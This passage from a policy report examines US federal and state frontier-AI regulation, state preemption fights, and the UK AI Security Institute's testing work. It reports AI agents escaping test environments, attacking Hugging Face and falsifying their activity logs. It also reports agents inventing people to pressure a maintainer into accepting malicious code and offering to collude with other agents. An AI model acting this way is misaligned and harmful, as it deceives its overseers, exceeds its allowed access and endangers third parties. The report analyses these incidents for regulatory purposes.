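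During an investigation, the FTC can demand documents and testimony. If it finds a violation, it can settle with the company or bring a case, and the resulting order often lasts 20 years. Its 2019 order against Facebook required an independent privacy committee of the board, an outside assessor and internal compliance officers. This structure is very close to the Accord's, except that Facebook could not withdraw from the order. The company, now Meta, also paid a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier order. In other cases, the commission has made companies delete algorithms built from improperly obtained data, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years.

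The FTC could give the Accord some legal force. If a company announces that an independent auditor has checked its controls when none has, the statement itself may be deceptive. The commission has used this theory in many cases against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. The theory applies only to false statements, so it would not cover a company that openly abandoned the Accord.

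Consumer law is a poor tool for stopping a dangerous model before release. The FTC usually acts after an injury, and to block a release it would have to persuade a judge that injury was likely. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act's basic ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A dispute over whether a laboratory's test environment was secure enough is very different from a false advertising case, although customers whose data an AI agent stole would have a more conventional complaint.

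It is uncertain whether the commission has the will or the power to act. In December 2025 it cancelled its year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it considered the order an unjustified burden on innovation. Ferguson now leads an investigation of the companies whose cooperation he needs as a vice chair of Clayton's force. The inquiry has produced no publicly known complaint or order.

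### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal in Congress for a federal regulator is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who also sponsored the bill on the testing centre, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and others. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

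The bill, H.R. 9925, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and sets stricter requirements for the larger developers. The requirements include model cards, a risk management framework, independent audits, reports of serious incidents and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of these resemble requirements in California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the audits are the main addition to SB 53.

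Under a new power, the commerce secretary could issue an "emergency order" suspending or restricting a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could apply to development and internal use as well as release, so it would cover the stages at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

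How often a secretary could use this power depends on what counts as catastrophic. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors' discussion draft from June set the threshold at death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, and proposed penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the bill keeps that definition, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have justified an order. The secretary would also need to know about a danger in time, and the testing centre in the same department has become weaker and more secretive.

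Other members of Congress have proposed their own ways to stop a model.

| Bill | What it covers | How it would stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Emergency order from the commerce secretary in case of imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, with a revenue test for those offered to others | Order from the Homeland Security Department to slow or shut down a system after certain serious incidents |
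| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Advanced AI development, and systems that meet the bill's definition of superintelligence | Pause on advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, and a ban on releasing superintelligence |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill has the heaviest known fines of the three, up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it would not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the breach began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least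 $500 million from the system in the previous year, so it would not cover a new model at release.

In exchange for federal oversight, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Safety groups had attacked a broader version of this restriction in the June draft. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

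On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would reverse the arrangement. States could keep laws more protective than the federal one, which would override only weaker laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. By the end of November, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

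Her revision removes much of what the industry wanted from the bill, because a company that must also follow a stricter Californian law gains little from a federal one. Trahan may therefore win more support among Democrats but lose the Republicans she needs. A floor also requires somebody to decide whether a state law that differs from the federal one is "more protective", a practical problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) identifies.

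### What the new majorities can do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This figure does not show how many of them want a regulator for frontier models, because data centres were a major local issue in their own right, and voters approved over 40 ballot measures restricting them.

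The House majority can pass the FRONTIER Act or a stricter bill on its own. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join. Trump could then veto the bill. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone voted and every Democrat supported the override, it would still need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

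A veto is likely but not certain. Trump might accept safety rules as part of a bill he wants for other reasons, such as the annual defence bill. In November, members of both parties were trying to attach limits on chip exports to that bill. The Accord could also help, because six companies have said in writing that its controls are critical and that putting them into law may make sense. They would find it awkward to oppose a short bill that did only that. Such a bill would make the audits compulsory without giving anyone the power to block a model.

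Even if the FRONTIER Act were signed into law, the decision to stop a model would belong to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss. A secretary is unlikely to use this emergency power against the wishes of a president who opposes slowing AI down. The law would still matter, because the audits and incident reports would continue under the next president, and a different secretary could use the power.

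Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Committee chairs can subpoena executives and documents, and Democrats have said they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They could ask why the testing centre stopped publishing reports on American models, who decided to restrict Anthropic's models, and what the Accord's auditors have found. The companies would probably answer most of these questions. The White House can resist subpoenas, and a court fight over one can outlast a two-year Congress. The Senate can also reject Trump's nominees, although he has often filled posts with acting officials. Members of the Super Intelligence Force do not need Senate confirmation.

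Democrats have not settled how to organise the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January. Bills that have not become law by then will expire, including the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan would have to reintroduce with or without Obernolte.

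## State laws and the federal effort to override them

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so the legal duties written specifically for their American developers come from the states. California legislated first, in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. All three laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but none lets an official stop a model. California had come close to enacting a much stronger law in 2024.

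### The bill Newsom vetoed

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bill would have applied to models costing at least $100 million to train. Before training such a model, according to a State Assembly analysis, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

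SB 1047 would also have created a Board of Frontier Models inside California's Government Operations Agency. Under the final version, the board would have approved rules on which models the law covered and how auditors worked, but it would not have licensed individual models. The power to stop a model would have rested with a court, acting at the attorney general's request. The law firm Foley & Lardner noted that an earlier version allowed a judge to order a model's full shutdown or deletion.

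A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and a later violation up to 30%. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its underlying concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Companies and researchers who publish their models' weights objected that they might be liable for harm done with a version somebody else had altered. Supporters answered that the bill required only reasonable care from the richest developers, and that a state should prepare for a disaster before it happens.

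Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller models can be dangerous, and training compute is becoming a worse guide to which models are. But this argument cannot have been his whole reason for the veto, because the law he signed exactly a year later also applies only to models above a compute threshold.

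### What SB 53 kept

Wiener also wrote that law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the written safety plan but drops most of the provisions that would have forced a developer to change it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Protocol required before training | Published framework, which the developer must follow |
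| Dangerous models | Release forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | None; the framework must describe the developer's use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report to the attorney general or labor commissioner | Protection for employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
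| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None to oversee developers |

SB 53 sends incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. The office also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. It can pass the incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that permits this does not mention the summaries. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

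The whistleblower section is stronger than its narrow coverage suggests. It protects an employee who reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, but not one who goes to a journalist. If a protected employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and show the reports to its directors every quarter.

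Legislators weakened the bill during its passage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that mattered a great deal in 2026.

### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York narrowed its RAISE Act in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped this prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate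 specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

Unlike California, New York will have a dedicated office. It will sit in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and it can write rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that large developers must file disclosure statements with the state, renew them every two years, and pay a proportionate share of the office's costs. This means the office doesn't depend entirely on the state's annual budget. It can also require developers to report or publish more than the act requires, so New York can adapt without passing another law.

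Illinois added the audits that California and New York had dropped when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must get unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements.

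Lawyers disagree about how much of this the state will see. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer must publish only a "high-level summary", and officials receive the report only if they request it.

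An Illinois audit will also be only as demanding as the framework the developer wrote for itself. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but these hardly exist yet for frontier models.

Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous whistleblower channel with monthly updates, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites these requirements as making Illinois's whistleblower rules stronger than California's. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

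California's 2026 additions, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. SB 813 originally would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury could have cited its certificate as a defence. In those versions, neither bill gave an official the power to stop a model. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that in 2026 Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents, two years after vetoing a bill that would have required one.

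| State | Who receives reports | Outside audit | Who can seek penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Not required by SB 53 | Attorney general |
| New York, from January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Not required | Attorney general; the new office also enforces some duties |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Annual from 2028 | Attorney general |

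No staffing figures for this work appear to be public in any of the three states.

### A serious incident in 2027

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer is using a new model internally. An agent built on it escapes the developer's control, breaks into a hospital's network and disables equipment, injuring a patient. All three laws count a loss of control that causes bodily injury as a "critical safety incident".

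1. Within 24 hours, if other patients are still in danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority under California's law, such as the police. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy's website, gives the same deadline for Illinois, where the report goes to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.
2. Within 72 hours, it must report to New York's new office, and to the Illinois officials if it has not already done so.
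3. Within 15 days of discovering the incident, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

The reports can be very short. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. California's office must review the report and may forward it. The public cannot obtain the report under the state's records law, but an annual summary should eventually include the incident, without names. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027.

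California's attorney general could sue under SB 53 only if the developer reported late, misled the public or broke its own framework, however badly the patient was hurt. Nobody in the three states could use these laws to order the developer to switch the model off. A state would have to ask a judge for that order, probably under much older laws on public nuisance or unfair business practices.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

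The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which physically injured nobody, tested SB 53's reporting requirement. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar though less certain view in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The three states define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

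SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The deception requirement looks easier to meet now than in July, because METR later found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to show. The act defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

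Snow's reading is therefore defensible, and the definition is mostly at fault. A developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly to find out whether the law requires a report, even though reports are meant to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or expose a security failure. They would also give officials the power to investigate.

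The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". There is a case for a narrow reporting duty, since an office with few specialists could learn less from hundreds of trivial reports than from a handful of serious ones. Arnold and Llerena address this problem by allowing slower, periodic reports for most events and keeping the short deadlines for emergencies.

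Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is plausibly right, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI has also changed its position. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security.

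### Enforcement so far

No state is publicly known to have brought a case under any of the three laws, and two of them have yet to take effect. The first public allegation came in February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that its framework was ambiguous on this point.

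At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law had been in effect for more than seven months, and this uncertainty is a poor result for a law meant mainly to create transparency.

Bonta sued OpenAI in November under nuisance and unfair competition law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape while assuring the public of constant oversight. These general laws suited him better than SB 53 because a judge can use them to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, but nobody knows in advance what a court will consider an unsafe test.

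Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who led the drafting of the three state laws, do not seem to think their laws are enough. In September they asked the leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as expecting the technology to "exceed the current speed of government action".

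### Washington against the states

Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop state AI laws before most of them existed. Their 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The president then tried to block the laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers that attempt through the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group.

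Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI rules the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to part of the money in a federal broadband programme. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but he can direct the government's lawyers to sue and try to withhold funds. A state may dispute in court whether Congress let him attach that condition to the funds.

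The administration also used political pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, sponsored a bill to require safety plans and incident reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so the dispute evidently did him little harm with his party's voters.

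Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act after the Justice Department and xAI sued. The act regulated AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, rather than frontier models, and required precautions against discrimination. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a version based mainly on giving people notice, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may not have been the only cause, since Colorado's politicians and businesses had argued about the act from the start.

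On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under it, a law like Colorado's original act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Courts recognise implied preemption, usually where a company cannot obey both state and federal law or where the state law obstructs Congress's aims. But the commission would need to identify a federal scheme that the state law conflicts with, and Congress has not passed one for AI. A policy statement also does not bind courts. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law.

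By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling on preemption. The administration has still had some success, because legislators who fear a lawsuit or the loss of federal money may weaken a bill before a court rules.

### One standard or many

The industry argues that the many state AI laws are hard to comply with, an argument that does not depend on the president's powers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company that operates nationally has to track all of them, and they can conflict. For example, Matt Schruers, who heads the group, said at a December panel that some online safety laws make a service verify its users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists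 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that small firms have the most trouble with such conflicts and that some may leave a state.

CCIA also estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

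The case for one standard is weaker for the frontier laws than for state AI laws in general. The frontier laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, put the heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and share a definition of a critical safety incident. California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar provision in Illinois that also covers audits. Companies would still face different deadlines and several agencies, but this is a minor burden for Google or OpenAI.

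A better argument for federal control is that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with threats to national security. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting, accept this. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the Californians in Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna said federal regulation was the better way.

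State officials object to losing their own laws before a federal one has proved adequate, but they mostly do not object to having a federal law. A bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress in September to regulate large AI models immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In June, 203 legislators from 42 states opposed a proposed three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it in court against other state measures. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the December panel. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

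Fiefia's division of labour is sensible if the federal government does its part. Until it does, a freeze would remove the only frontier AI statutes in the country. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would at least replace the state duties it blocked with federal ones, and its Democratic sponsor now wants to let stricter state laws remain in force.

More state laws are likely in the meantime. Lau and colleagues report that in November Democrats won full control of six more state governments, as well as attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Fiefia, who moves to Utah's Senate in January, plans to reintroduce his bill.

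## The UK institute and the international bodies

Britain's testing body is better funded than its American counterpart and publishes far more about American models, but it tests them only because their developers agree.

### From taskforce to security institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, gave it £100 million, and put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge that June. In November 2023, the month of the first international AI summit, the government made it a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* quotes its founding mission, which was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

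Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, the US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and critics took the change as a gesture to Washington. Much of the institute's work stayed the same. It had studied hacking and biological weapons from the start, and it continued to study how AI systems might escape human control.

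The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute created it, so ministers could close it or change its job. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The government added £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

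The institute has priority access to a group of publicly funded supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. That is plenty for testing other people's models, but training a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take well over a year at typical efficiency. The institute therefore can't build its own frontier model to study and has to study the companies' models instead.

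Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute anything like access to its models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it such access later that year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. They still consider it highly effective, partly because its pre-release testing has uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities.

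### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had been testing models' hacking abilities since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older ones.

The testers used long simulations and short exercises like the ones the American centre gave OpenAI's o1. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

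The main simulation was a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, set in an industrial plant, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

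The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against good defences. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

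The institute did not report that its tests changed the release. Anthropic had already chosen to limit access when it announced the model. It may have considered the institute's early results, but neither has published evidence of that. The tests were still useful to everyone else because they independently supported a claim that could have been marketing, since a company that calls its own model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how capable it is.

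### The agents that left the test

In July 2026 the institute had an accident of its own while comparing two simulated networks. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. In ten of the runs, agents had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

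In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The institute found no evidence of harm to anyone outside, but admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

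The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure everything the models could do, so the agents had not broken out of a sealed environment. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. These instructions were only part of the cause, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct ones.

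Staff contained the problem within about an hour of noticing it, but the activity had begun on 25 July. The institute acknowledged that nobody had been watching the runs live and that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for such access and is adding live monitoring. It also planned an outside review by METR.

These changes concern the institute's own tests. It reported no change to the release of either model, and it had tested both in configurations that the public could not buy. It was more candid than several developers, who disclosed similar incidents weeks or months late. However, the institute had made roughly the same mistake that OpenAI made before the attack on Hugging Face, which weakens any assumption that public testers will be more careful than private ones.

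In a third result, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the institute's hardest hacking test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of computing. The institute had expected the test to last for months. As usual, it published the result after the model's release, in this case two weeks later, on 1 December 2026. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested an earlier version and that the public one had stricter safeguards.

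The institute's work has most clearly affected those safeguards. Developers have described weaknesses it found, many of which they can fix without delaying a launch. No company is publicly known to have cancelled or postponed a release because of the institute's findings.

Even a well-timed warning about one company's model gives limited time to respond. The institute found that two leading Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The developers of these models do not need the institute's cooperation, and nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded.

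### The law Labour promised

Labour planned to put the institute's access on a legal footing. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* reports that Kyle had said before the election that a Labour government would legally require companies to share their test results. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new Labour government's programme, repeated the promise in vaguer terms.

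The first plan was for a short bill that would have required developers of large language models to submit them to the institute for testing, according to Tech Monitor. A witness told Parliament's human rights committee that the government described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness thought this so narrow that the bill would do little about systems already in use.

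The bill never appeared. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had held it back because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They then caused further delay by deciding on a larger bill that would also cover copyright, over which AI companies and the creative industries were in a bitter dispute. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* noted that after a year in office the government had not even published a consultation.

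The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills and no further regulation of AI. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the omission notable because the programme included many other digital bills. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) highlights a bill that would instead let companies test new products under temporarily relaxed rules.

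There is a reasonable case for delaying the law. Britain hosts few frontier developers, and a company that disliked a British law could launch its models there late or not at all. The institute already gets early access to most of the important American models, and it could have lost some of that access in a hostile dispute over a bill. But the delay leaves ministers relying on the companies' cooperation, which the companies can withdraw.

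On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose 12 members come from both houses and several parties, called for a wide-ranging AI bill. Its inquiry had lasted about a year and received more than 70 written submissions. The committee found that British law mostly applies to those who use an AI system rather than those who design it. Regulators cannot test systems before release or block those they consider unacceptable, according to Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a reprint of the committee's summary.

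The committee called for an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reported that the bill would ban some uses of AI and might require approval before high-risk systems are released. A single independent regulator would monitor risks, write codes of practice and punish breaches. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to look for risks to human rights and try to prevent them.

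Those proposals include blocking power, but frontier models were not the committee's main concern. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives as examples sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, automated discipline at work and facial recognition in public. A regulator designed for those problems might review a police camera system carefully but have no one able to judge whether a new model could run a cyberattack. For that, it would probably need the institute's staff, or at least their results.

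By early December the government had not introduced such a bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" against AI-assisted attacks, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. The bill ministers are now advancing covers the security of services such as hospitals, energy and water, and does not regulate the training or release of models.

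### Bletchley, Seoul and the companies that signed

Britain also tried to lead internationally. Sunak held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that governments should work together to address it. At the same summit, a smaller group of governments, not including China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. The institute's voluntary access to models grew out of that agreement.

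The Bletchley summit also commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, which may be its most lasting product. Yoshua Bengio led the review, and his team published full editions in 2025 and 2026.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made more precise promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Four more companies signed later.

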